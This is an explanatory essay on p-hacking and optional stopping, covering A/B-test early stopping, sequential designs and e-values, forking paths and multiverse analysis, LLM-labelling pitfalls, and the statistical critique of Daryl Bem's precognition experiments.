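In a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) that Sanborn and Hills cite, 58 per cent of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22 per cent admitted to stopping early because they had found what they were looking for. These groups may overlap.

Founders have even more opportunity to stop when the result looks good, because software shows them the result as it changes. In an A/B test, a company sends visitors at random to two versions of a web page and compares what they do. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues studied 2,101 such tests from the platform Optimizely in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018). In 2014, Optimizely's dashboard showed a running confidence figure and declared a winner when the figure crossed a threshold. Users could stop a test whenever they liked. The data included each test's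 daily results, so Berman and colleagues could compare tests just below a threshold with tests just above it. A sudden jump in stopping at the threshold would suggest that crossing it led users to stop.

They estimated that about 73 per cent of experimenters stopped as soon as a positive effect reached 90 per cent confidence (a p-value of 0.10). Among tests stopped this way, the share of significant results with no real effect behind them rose from 33 to 40 per cent. The increase was modest because the share was already high. About three-quarters of the changes that companies tested did nothing, so there would have been many false discoveries even if everyone had waited.

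The 73 per cent figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, gave 57 per cent for the same 2,101 tests and a rise from 33 to 42 per cent. In 2019 Andrew Gelman's blog published an anonymous reader's criticism under the title *Study of p-hacking optional stopping seems p-hacked*. A later paper by two of the same researchers, *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022), uses a larger set of 2,766 tests. Its abstract gives no figure for early stopping, but estimates that 18 to 25 per cent of results significant at the 5 per cent level are false, mostly because about 70 per cent of the effects tested are truly zero.

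*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* covers 2,270 tests by 242 firms on another platform and reports "essentially no evidence for p-hacking". Its 2020 working paper, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation*, describes the method. If people stop as soon as they reach significance, final p-values should pile up just below 0.05. They did not, even though the dashboard changed a result from "pending" to "actionable" at exactly that point. Simulations indicated that the method would have detected even a modest amount of p-hacking.

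The two studies differ in their platforms, customers and methods, and Berman and colleagues focused on clicks while the other study focused mainly on sales. The other study suggests economic incentives as one possible reason for its result, and people may be more careful when money depends on the answer. Early stopping is easy, but it is uncertain how common it is among companies. There is stronger evidence that most of their ideas have no effect.

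### When adding a few more people does little harm

Reinagel thinks few researchers behave as the usual warnings assume. In her simulation with 43 per cent false positives, three-quarters of the runs continued after a p-value above 0.9, and she has never met an experimental biologist who would do that. She therefore simulated a more cautious researcher, who starts with eight animals per group, adds four at a time only while the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, and never goes beyond 32. This raised the false-positive rate only from 5 to 6.25 per cent, and it raised the chance of detecting a real effect of one standard deviation from 46 to 58 per cent.

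Whether adding data after a near miss makes positive results more trustworthy depends on how many of the ideas tested are true. Reinagel assumed that one in ten had a real effect. When she used a stricter cut-off of 0.01 and added data only for p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, the share of positives that were true rose from 70 to 73 per cent. Near misses are more likely than other failures to be real effects, and a little more data is enough to detect many of them. At a cut-off of 0.05, her figures for power and false positives imply that the share stays at about 51 per cent. It fell in some other simulations, which used larger starting samples or allowed additions over a wider range of p-values.

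Reinagel's argument is a good defence of a researcher who gets p = 0.07, adds a few animals and reports having done so. It doesn't defend the capsule researcher, whose first p-value was 0.27 and who would have given up after 100 people under Reinagel's rule. Reinagel also rejects unplanned additions in strictly confirmatory studies, such as drug approval trials, because nobody can know what a researcher without a plan would have done if the data had been different. She acknowledges that her view of what biologists usually do comes from her own experience, not from a survey.

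### Corrections that allow looking

A researcher can honestly check her results early if she uses a stricter cut-off. In 1974 Klim McPherson published a two-page note for doctors with a table of suitable cut-offs. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) gives his example of ten looks. Testing at 5 per cent each time produces a false positive nearly 20 per cent of the time, but a cut-off of 1.07 per cent at each look brings the overall rate back to 5 per cent. Dividing 5 per cent by ten would give 0.5 per cent, which is stricter than necessary because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

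Suppose the capsule researcher plans ten looks, one after every 50 people in each group. At a cut-off of 1.07 per cent, z must pass about 2.55 instead of 1.96. At the first look, the standard deviation of the gain is 1 word, so she may stop if the gain is at least 2.55 words. At the tenth look, there are 500 people in each group and the standard deviation is 0.32 words, so a gain of 0.81 words is enough. If she had planned only a single look at the end, she would have needed a gain of 0.62 words. Her p-value of 0.04 at the third look would have been above the cut-off, so she would have had to continue.

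Statisticians call these group-sequential designs. McPherson insisted that the protocol fix the number and timing of the looks in advance, an early use of what researchers now call preregistration. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a design whose cut-off is very strict at first and relaxes to nearly the ordinary one by the final look. Lan and DeMets (1983) made the timing flexible by letting researchers divide the 5 per cent risk of a false positive among the looks as the data come in. American and European drug regulators endorsed such designs in 1998.

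An experiment on a website may have no natural end, so some platforms use always-valid tests, which keep the false-positive rate below a set level however often anyone checks the results. Optimizely introduced such tests in 2015, and *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017) describes a version by Johari and colleagues. A more general approach uses e-values, which de Heide helped to develop with Peter Grünwald and Wouter Koolen. An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that he will ever have £20 is at most 1 in 20, for the same reason as in Kerridge's proof. Rejecting the null hypothesis when he reaches £20 is therefore a valid test at the 5 per cent level, whenever he stops.

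The founder with the sales page could run such a test by sending each visitor at random to the old version or a new one. If the new version makes no difference, each sale is equally likely to come from either. He bets that 60 per cent of sales will come from the new one. Each sale from the new version multiplies his money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each sale from the old one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so if the versions are equally good, he gains nothing on average. After 100 sales, 62 from the new version would leave him with about £17, and 63 would leave him with about £25, enough to stop. An ordinary test for an improvement, with a single check planned after 100 sales, would need only 59. The betting test needs four more because it lets him check the result after every sale.

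With twenty new versions, he can split a single £1 between them, 5p each, and stop when the total reaches £20. If nearly all of that has to come from one version, its 5p must grow about 400-fold. He must not start each version with a fresh £1 and report whichever reaches £20, because that would give him twenty chances again.

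## The garden of forking paths: one analysis among many that could have been run

The founder can split his £1 between twenty versions because he knows in advance that there are twenty. A researcher who decides how to analyse her data after looking at them has no such number. Suppose the capsule researcher runs another trial with 50 women and 50 men, half of each sex taking the capsule. The average gain is 1 word overall, too small to test, but the women gained 2.6 words and the men lost 0.6. She has read that men's and women's memories differ, so she runs only one test, on the women, and gets p = 0.03, counting only gains.

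If the men had done better, she would have tested them instead and found a reason for that too. A useless capsule therefore had two chances to appear effective. As with two separate trials, the chance of at least one success is 9.75 per cent. Because she always tests the sex that gained more, her single test succeeds as often as if she had tested both sexes and hidden the failure. If she would also have accepted a gain over all 100 people, or a difference between the sexes in either direction, the chance rises to about 13.5 per cent, provided she can spot the most striking comparison.

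These unused alternatives are forking paths, the different analyses a researcher would have run had the data come out differently. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, took the name from a story by Borges. They write T for a test, y for the data and φ (phi) for the choices that go into the test, such as whom to leave out and which groups to compare. They then distinguish four procedures:

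- **T(y).** There is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- **T(y; φ).** Several tests are possible, and she picks one before seeing the data.
- **T(y; φ(y)).** She runs one test, but the data determine her choices, so other data would have led to another test.
- **T(y; φⱼ) for j = 1, ..., J.** She runs J tests and reports the best.

Fishing, or p-hacking, usually means trying several analyses or samples and reporting those that reach significance. The capsule researcher instead ran one test that depended on the data, T(y; φ(y)), and reported it as if she had chosen it in advance, T(y; φ). Her 0.03 is the probability of a gain of at least 2.6 words among women if the capsule were useless. That figure is right for someone who would have tested the women whatever the data showed. For someone who tests whichever sex gained more, the probability of a gain that large is about 6.5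 per cent.

### One hypothesis and a hundred tests

Gelman and Loken give the example of a short mathematics test taken by Democrats and Republicans, with some questions about health care and others about the military. The hypothesis is that context matters, so Democrats should do better on the health care questions and Republicans on the military ones. Many results would fit this hypothesis, although it sounds like a single prediction before anyone sees the scores.

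| Result | Why it would count as support |
|---|---|
| The pattern appears in men but not in women | Men are more ideological |
| The pattern appears in women but not in men | Women are more sensitive to context |
| Neither sex shows a significant pattern, but the sexes differ significantly | Either explanation will do |
| The pattern appears only in men questioned by women | The interviewer is part of the context |
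| The sexes differ on health care but not on the military | Health care is the livelier political issue |
| The contrast is between partisans and everyone else | Only partisans respond to political context |

The researcher also has to turn a seven-point scale of party identification into Democrats and Republicans, and decide what to do with independents. Three ways of dividing the scale, four ways of handling sex (everyone, men, women, or the difference between them), three choices of interviewer (all, male or female) and three of context (both, health care or the military) already make 108 analyses. Many overlap, so the formula for independent trials would overstate the chance of a false positive. Still, Gelman and Loken think someone who searched through such a set would almost certainly find a result significant at 0.05, and perhaps at 0.01.

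They don't think researchers usually make that search. A researcher looks at the data, notices that the men show the pattern, remembers that men are more ideological, and runs one test. She can truthfully say she had the hypothesis before she began, but it didn't determine which of the 108 tests she would run.

### Why researchers sincerely deny it

When critics raise this problem, researchers tend to hear an accusation of fishing. They reply, truthfully, that they ran one analysis, and they take this to mean that they chose it in advance. They see only one data set, and each step seems obvious given those data, so they don't experience it as a choice.

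In 2013 the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. When Gelman suggested that they could have reported many other comparisons, they replied that they had run the studies solely to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this. But an effect for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. If the effect had appeared in the online sample of adults but not in the student sample, Beall and Tracy could have explained the difference by age.

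Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, a choice they called standard practice in their field. Durante and colleagues published their study of voting and the menstrual cycle, discussed earlier for its implausibly large effect, in the same journal that year. They compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy reported an effect among women in general, whereas Durante and colleagues reported opposite effects in single women and in women with partners. The two studies show that teams with similar theories and methods can take different paths and each regard their own as the natural one, though they don't prove that either team would have changed its rules if the data had been different.

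### Strong arms and the redistribution of wealth

Gelman and Loken's best-documented case is *The Ancestral Logic of Politics*, in which Petersen and colleagues (2013) started from a model of animal conflict where stronger animals fight harder for a larger share. They predicted that stronger men would press their own interests in politics, so that strong poor men would favour redistributing wealth and strong rich men would oppose it. They measured the flexed biceps of students in Argentina and the United States, and asked a national sample of Danes to measure their own. In all three countries, the link between arm size and support for redistribution depended on men's socioeconomic status, as predicted, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.007 (counting only results in the predicted direction). They found no significant pattern of this kind among women.

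Arm size by itself was not significantly associated with men's views in any of the three countries. Gelman and Loken are sure that if stronger men had simply been more conservative, or less conservative, a good explanation would have followed. They also suspect that arm size among students partly stands in for age, since political attitudes change around that age. The result survived when Petersen and colleagues adjusted for age, body mass and ideology, but they did not allow for the possibility that age affects richer and poorer students differently, which is the adjustment Gelman and Loken wanted.

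The paper's supplement describes a choice that was clearly made after seeing the data. Each country had its own questionnaire, and Petersen and colleagues gave some of the American students all three to show that they measured the same thing. With the six Danish questions, the predicted result was not significant. They then noticed that two of the six, about state control of business and equal economic conditions for everyone, agreed poorly with the others, and reasoned that such European ideas might sound odd to Americans. When they dropped those two questions, the result became significant.

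The reasoning is sensible, and Petersen and colleagues reported the episode openly. But they probably would not have looked for weak questions if all six had worked. On the usual scale of internal consistency, where 1 is perfect, the Danish questions scored 0.75 in the American sample before the change and 0.72 after it (shorter questionnaires tend to score lower). The Argentine questionnaire scored only 0.47 in Argentina, yet the main analysis there kept all four of its questions. The result was significant with all four and with the best two. The dropped questions, however, belong to a supplementary check, and the main American result does not depend on them because it came from the American questionnaire.

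In *Upper-Body Strength and Political Egalitarianism*, Petersen and Lasse Laustsen later used twelve samples and mainly found that stronger men are more in favour of inequality, though not on every measure. Ulvgraven (2018), in *Muscular men prefer an unequal society*, a summary for Aarhus University, adds that stronger men tend to favour limited redistribution. Petersen and Laustsen's study covers broader attitudes than the 2013 study, so the two don't flatly contradict each other. But the 2013 study did not find a general link between strength and conservative views, and such a link now counts as support for much the same theory, as Gelman and Loken had said it would.

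### What each choice costs

Simmons and colleagues call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They looked at about 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times and found that researchers variously discarded responses faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The cutoff for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Because none of these rules is wrong, each is easy to justify afterwards.

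They simulated 15,000 experiments in which nothing had any effect, with 20 people in each group, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at 0.05.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or report a gender difference in the effect | 11.7% |
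| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose the measure and add people | 14.4% |
| Choose the measure, add people and use gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A stricter cut-off of 0.01 still lets through 21.5 per cent when the researcher may do all four.

They also ran a real experiment to show how normal a false result can look. Students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth, than students who listened to another song (p = 0.04). The short report mentions 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. The full version shows that there were 34 students and a third song, that the experimenters checked the results after about every ten people, and that they also asked about things like Canadian quarterbacks and the square root of 100. Without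 the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* that people remember the 60 per cent false-positive rate but forget that reaching it requires all four choices in the table. No single choice raises the rate above 12.6 per cent. He considers using all four in every study a kind of fraud that the profession tolerates. From his own analysis of published results in social psychology, he estimates the share of false positives at about 15 per cent, with a range of uncertainty from 10 to 47 per cent.

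He is right that 60.7 per cent is not an estimate of how much of psychology is false. That depends on how many of the ideas were true and how many researchers behave like this. But the comparison with fraud fits only people who run the analyses and know that they did. For a researcher who looks at the data and then chooses a single test, 60.7 per cent is an upper limit, because her test can be significant only if at least one of the available analyses is. She reaches that limit if she always picks a significant analysis when there is one. If she sometimes misses it, her rate is lower, and nobody can calculate the exact figure without knowing what she would have done with other data.

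### Judging a study by analyses nobody ran

Gelman and Loken defend criticising a researcher for tests she didn't run on data she didn't get. This seems unfair, and they admit that it looks paradoxical, but they attribute the paradox to the p-value. As in the fruit-fly example, a p-value depends on results that never happened, so anyone who relies on one has already made a claim about other data. For the same reason, Gelman thinks the American Statistical Association asked for too little when it told researchers to disclose every analysis they ran, as he explains in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*. The capsule researcher ran only one test, so her p-value of 0.03 would still be wrong even if she disclosed every analysis she ran.

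She can reply that she would have tested only the women whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken find this implausible when researchers have written no plan beforehand and colleagues in the same field analyse similar data differently. Or she can agree that other data would have led to another analysis and say that a paper ought to report what its author found. They have some sympathy for this reply, since their own best hypotheses have often come from looking at data. A commenter on Gelman's blog gives an example from a study of tumours, in which the results depended on the day of the week of the biopsy because Friday's samples waited in a freezer until Monday, which nobody had thought to plan for. But if she gives this second reply, she has to give up the p-value, since she can no longer say that a useless capsule would produce such a result only 3 per cent of the time.

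In *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, Rubin (2017) accepts the argument for only one school of statistics. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson justified significance tests by their error rate over a long run of repetitions, and the other paths matter in that long run. Ronald Fisher used p-values to weigh the evidence in one sample, and Bayesians also consider only the data they have. Rubin argues that tests nobody ran are irrelevant on either of these views. He compares the Neyman-Pearson researcher to someone who makes a choice in our universe and must answer for different choices in other universes.

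As in the dispute about stopping rules, a Bayesian can ignore what the capsule researcher would have done, but he can't ignore the men's results. Among the women alone, a gain of 2.6 words is about 5.4 times as probable if the capsule adds 2.5 words as if it does nothing. But if it adds 2.5 words for everyone, the men's loss of 0.6 is very surprising. With both sexes included, the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.5, which slightly favours no effect. The researcher can keep the 5.4 by claiming that the capsule works only in women, but that narrower claim had a lower prior. Gelman and Loken likewise argue that Bayesian analyses in general should use all the data, including the comparisons that the researcher didn't highlight.

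Rubin also counts what he calls result-neutral choices as forking paths. These are choices that do not aim at a significant result, such as a rule to transform the scores if they are lopsided. Three such rules make eight possible tests, and he puts the chance of a false positive at 33.66 per cent, using the formula for eight independent trials. He therefore recommends dividing the significance cut-off by the number of possible tests, and warns that preregistration (recording the hypothesis, sample and analysis before seeing the data) does not help if the plan contains such rules.

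His figure is too high because it is the chance that at least one of eight independent tests would succeed, and a researcher who follows the rules runs only one. Suppose the capsule researcher decides whether to transform the scores by looking at all 100 together, without knowing who took the capsule. If the capsule does nothing, her decision cannot favour the capsule group, so her overall chance of success is 5 per cent, whichever test she ends up with. The danger comes from choices connected with the result, like testing the women because they gained. Even a rule that sounds neutral can be connected with the result if she applies it only when the first analysis disappoints her, or if she uses it to remove extreme scores from each group separately.

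### Running every reasonable analysis

Instead of reporting only one analysis, researchers can show readers the others they could have run. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman prefers presenting all the relevant comparisons to preregistering a single one. Ideally, he would estimate them together in one model, which pulls the most extreme estimates towards the rest.

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options at every step, runs every combination and reports all the results. If the capsule researcher has two measures of recall and two rules about extreme scores, and can choose whether to adjust for age and whether to adjust for education, she has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 analyses to report. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced the method in 2016 in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They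 applied it to the data of Durante and colleagues and found that several of the published results were significant under some reasonable combinations of choices but not under others.

A multiverse can also mislead. Rubin points out that some of the alternative analyses may not suit the data, so a failure among them means less than it seems to. And if 12 of 16 analyses succeed, that is much weaker evidence than 12 successful trials, because all 16 use the same people. If the capsule group in the seventeenth trial happened to have good memories, most reasonable analyses would favour the capsule. A multiverse of that trial would protect readers from a selectively chosen analysis, but they would still learn nothing about the other 19 trials.

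Giving the same data to many analysts also shows how much the choices matter. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to send off players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect, all in the same direction, and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

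None of these teams needed a particular answer in order to publish. A researcher who did could have chosen a respectable analysis of the same matches that gave an odds ratio near 3, or another that gave one below 1. But most of the teams agreed on the direction, and someone who saw all 29 results would reasonably conclude that there was probably a modest association in these data.

### New paths from language models

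Social scientists increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to label texts, such as marking which tweets treat content moderation as a problem. The researcher chooses a model and writes a prompt, and each combination produces slightly different labels and so a different data set. Changing the prompt costs almost nothing compared with recruiting another 100 volunteers.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how these choices affect the conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had human labels, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted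 a conclusion as wrong if it disagreed with the one drawn from the human labels.

Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, showed a significant difference in 26 per cent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time. Baumann and colleagues weighted the two kinds of case equally and put the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31 per cent for the best models and about 50 per cent for the smallest. These risks apply to a researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt and never tries another.

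A researcher who tries different models and prompts, then chooses among the results, can get a wrong answer far more often. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68 per cent of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could get a false positive for about 70 per cent of the hypotheses.

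Accurate labels offer less protection than one would expect. Suppose that 20 per cent of tweets treat moderation as a problem, whether or not they mention Donald Trump, and that a model labels 2,000 tweets, half of which mention him. Its only mistakes are to add the label wrongly to 50 of the tweets about Trump. It labels 97.5 per cent of the tweets correctly, but the measured rates are 25 per cent for tweets about Trump and 20 per cent for the rest, a difference with p = 0.007. More tweets would make the p-value smaller still, because the mistakes all raise the rate for tweets about Trump. In one of the real tasks, labels that scored 93 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

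Some of these errors are less serious than they look. Baumann and colleagues treat a non-significant result from the human labels as the truth, so when the human p-value is just above 0.05, a few changed labels are enough to create a "false positive". The error rate was highest near the cut-off, where it approached 70 per cent, but it remained substantial far from it. The models are also old now. Larger models did better within each family, though with diminishing returns. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lowered the risk for Llama models only from 37 to 32 per cent.

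Preregistering the model and prompt, or even committing to a model that nobody has released yet, would stop a researcher from trying several and choosing the result she prefers. It would not correct for a model that makes more mistakes about one group than about the other. For that she needs some human labels. In the same study, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 per cent, although such a small sample will miss many real differences.

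## Abandoning weak starts and restarting with changes: Daryl Bem's precognition experiments

Most researchers who drop failed variants of an idea never describe how they did it. The social psychologist Daryl Bem did, some years after publishing what looked like strong evidence that people can sense the future. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants at Cornell University, and all but one gave a significant result.

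Bem took familiar psychology experiments and reversed the order of events. In the first, a student saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose a side at random only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, students found it 53.1 per cent of the time (p = 0.01), compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With other pictures they did no better than chance. In the last two experiments, students recalled as many words as they could from a list and then practised typing some of them. They recalled more of the words they later practised. The average effect across the nine experiments was 0.22 standard deviations, which would be a gain of 1.1 words in the capsule trials.

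Bem's experiments convinced few psychologists that precognition exists. In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) cited casinos' profits as evidence against it. A roulette player who could foresee the winning colour 53.1 per cent of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a spin, would have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching €1 million before going broke, even after the house's advantage. They also gave precognition an illustrative prior probability of 10^-20, which a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise only to about 2 × 10^-19. Hardly any experiment could overcome a prior that low, but even a much higher one would justify doubt. A low prior doesn't explain how Bem got his results, though.

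### What Bem did with a weak start

Bem worked on the project for about ten years. Student assistants ran the sessions, and he paid each participant $5 out of his own pocket. In 2017 he told the journalist Daniel Engber that when an experiment "just wasn't going anywhere", he would "abandon it and restart it with changes". He reported some of these changes in the paper and left out others, and he "didn't keep very close track" of which experiments he had discarded. Jade Wu, who worked in the lab as an undergraduate, remembered him adjusting the number of trials and the timing of what students saw. Bem conceded that he had probably been very sloppy at the beginning and that some of the criticism could be valid, but said he had never been dishonest.

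Unlike the capsule researcher, who could have counted the failures in her notebooks, Bem apparently couldn't have counted his, so anyone who wants to know what he left out has to infer it from the data he kept.

### Luck, early stopping and hidden failures

Ulrich Schimmack obtained those data from Bem in 2015 and published his analysis in *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* on Replication Index. He counts ten tests of precognition in the nine experiments, and nine of the ten were significant. If precognition doesn't exist and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result, the chance of getting at least nine is about 1 in 54 billion, so he rules out luck alone.

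Optional stopping fits some features of the data. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 people, the smaller ones tended to show larger effects, and the p-values clustered just below the cut-off. Schimmack simulated a researcher who stops at the first significant result between 50 and 200 participants. With no real effect, this researcher got a significant result in only 30 per cent of attempts. At that rate, the chance of nine or more significant results in ten attempts is still only about 1 in 7,000.

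Bem could also have run full-sized experiments and hidden the failures. To get nine lucky successes, he would have needed about 180 experiments with some 18,000 participants, at a cost of $90,000. Schimmack thinks ten years might have been enough time, but he points out that any researcher of Bem's standing should realise that nine successes in 180 attempts are no evidence.

### The first fifty participants

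Schimmack then split each data set into the first 50 participants and the next 50. These are the p-values, counting only results in the predicted direction:

| Experiment | Participants 1–50 | Participants 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.069 |
| 6, first test | 0.412 | 0.126 |
| 6, second test | 0.023 | 0.410 |
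| 7 | 0.020 | 0.338 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.318 |
| 9 | 0.003 | none (stopped at 50) |

Eight of the ten tests are significant in the first 50 participants, and none of the nine available is significant in the next 50. A real effect of 0.22 would reach significance in a little under half of all groups of 50, whether early or late, so each column should have had about four significant results.

Schimmack argues that Bem looked at the results after a few participants. If they were weak, he dropped the experiment, changed something and started again. If they were strong, he carried on and kept the early participants in the sample. A strong start can make the whole experiment significant even if later participants show no effect. For example, if the first 50 people give a z of 2.33 (p = 0.01) and the next 50 show no effect, the z for all 100 is 2.33/√2 = 1.65, which is still just significant.

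The same habit would have given Bem a reason to ignore his failures. After ten participants, a useless procedure has about a one in three chance of showing an effect larger than 0.3 in either direction. Two versions of an experiment can therefore give very different results by chance alone, and a researcher who has just changed the timing will naturally attribute the difference to the timing. In his paper Bem wrote that successful replication often depends on "subtle and unknown factors". Someone who believes this has little reason to repeat a success exactly, and so is unlikely to find out that it was a fluke.

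Bem's seventh experiment had a significant result after 50 participants, but no longer did after 200. It was the only failure he included among the nine.

All this is an inference from the data. Bem's remarks to Engber support the claim that he dropped weak starts, but no surviving record shows when he looked at his results or how many experiments he dropped. One reader of Schimmack's post objected that the method would take too many people. If Bem had looked once, after ten participants, and continued only when the result was already significant, most of those early results would have lost their significance over the next 90 participants. Nine successes would still have taken about 18,000 people, no fewer than if he had run every experiment to full size and hidden the failures.

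Bem would have needed far fewer participants if he had checked his results more often. Suppose that each participant was equally likely to score above or below chance, and that Bem dropped an experiment as soon as the low scores outnumbered the high ones and ran the rest to 100 people. The average attempt would then use 15 people, about one attempt in 63 would succeed, and nine successes would take roughly 8,500 people. That estimate is on the low side, because a real researcher wouldn't abandon a procedure after one disappointing student, but it is less than half the number he would have needed if he had run every experiment to full size and hidden the failures.

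If Bem selected only strong starts, the results from later participants should have leaned either way by chance. Yet all nine p-values in the second column of the table are below 0.5, so all nine results lean in the predicted direction, which has a 1 in 512 probability by chance. Schimmack notes that these results also vary less than expected by chance, and infers that some selection continued after the first 50 participants. Someone who believes in precognition could instead see a small real effect. New data are the best way to decide between these two explanations.

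### Bem's defence

Wagenmakers and colleagues doubted that Bem had fixed his hypotheses in advance, although the wording of his paper suggests he had. The first experiment also included neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and they suspected that he would have offered a different explanation if one of these had produced the effect. They quoted his earlier advice to students to examine the data from every angle and go on a "fishing expedition" for anything interesting.

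A physician who signs herself Linda posted more direct evidence in the comments on Replication Index. Bem's 2003 conference paper had already described the first 50 participants of the fifth experiment in his 2011 paper. The numbers of men and women, the 55.8 per cent success rate and the test statistic all match. In 2003 he wrote that he had shown these students six kinds of picture to see whether any kind would produce an effect. Only the strongly unpleasant ones did, and he then treated the other five kinds as controls. The 2011 paper describes the experiment as a comparison of unpleasant pictures with neutral controls from the start. Even if no kind of picture has an effect, testing six kinds gives about a 26 per cent chance of at least one apparent success.

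This is a second possible reason for the decline between the two columns. In the fifth experiment, Bem chose his hypothesis after seeing the first 50 participants, so the p-value of 0.013 for that group is too low. The next 50 seem to come from a later series, when he already had the hypothesis, and the p-value for them is 0.069. Linda thinks he may have followed forking paths without noticing, and she doesn't accuse him of lying.

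Bem also argued that his experiments, like most in social psychology, had needed extensive pilot testing, during which researchers routinely discard procedures. His paper mentions three sets of results that he left out, including one small experiment that found nothing. Lee Ross, a close friend who reviewed the paper for the journal, told Engber that its level of proof was ordinary for psychology, with the usual failings. Schimmack replies that researchers can leave out pilot results only if they leave out all of them, so if promising pilots become part of the final experiments, the disappointing ones must be counted too. According to a passage that Linda quotes, Bem denied in an email to Schimmack that he had discarded failed experiments or let results guide his decisions, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Engber.

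His main defence is that other people have repeated his results. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. In a reply to Schimmack, Bem said that 69 of these were independent replications, with about 10,000 participants. He said their combined result was highly significant (z = 4.16) and their effect was 0.24, slightly larger than his own. But a summary of *Feeling the future* gives the average effect in the independent replications as only 0.06. The 0.24 comes from p-curve analysis, which estimates the effect from the significant results alone. If every replication had been measuring a true effect of 0.24, the plain average would also have been about 0.24, or higher if failures had gone unreported.

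An effect of 0.06 would still be remarkable if it were real. Schimmack answers that leaving out Bem's experiments doesn't remove selection from everyone else's. Wagenmakers told Engber that the effect disappears in studies that came out after Bem's, whereas Bem says that both the earlier and the later replications are significant.

### Replications by believers and sceptics

Bem wanted other people to test his claim. According to an article from the Society for Psychical Research, his early work aimed to produce a simple demonstration that any competent experimenter, even a sceptical one, could repeat. He gave other researchers his materials and instructions, which few psychologists did at the time.

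Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, preregistered three exact replications of one of Bem's word-recall experiments, with 150 people in all, and found no significant effect (p = 0.83). That sample was small, but Jeff Galak, Leif Nelson and colleagues ran seven experiments with 3,289 people for *Correcting the Past* (2012), and their average effect was 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. According to Replication Index, when they compared all the available experiments, the only factor that made a significant difference was whether Bem had run the experiment himself. A database of replications, FORRT's *Feeling the future*, lists eight attempts, of which seven failed and one had mixed results, though it covers far fewer studies than Bem's meta-analysis.

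Bem objected that online samples were unsuitable and that recalling words might involve too much slow, deliberate thinking for precognition to work. Yet his own last recall experiment had reached p = 0.003 with only 50 students. He and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler also suggested that believers might get better results than sceptics. To test this, Bem joined Marilyn Schlitz and Arnaud Delorme in a preregistered replication of another of his experiments, planned for a dozen laboratories. According to Engber, the planned analysis found no precognition and no link between the results and the experimenters' beliefs. After seeing the data, the three added new statistical tests and described the evidence as "highly significant". They preregistered two more experiments to check the new analysis.

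The Transparent Psi Project tried to settle such objections before collecting any data. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe how 29 people, including Bem, agreed on a protocol for repeating his first experiment. Fifteen of them accepted his interpretation and 14 rejected it. The software sent every guess straight to a public database, so nobody could drop a weak start unnoticed. Outside auditors also checked the work.

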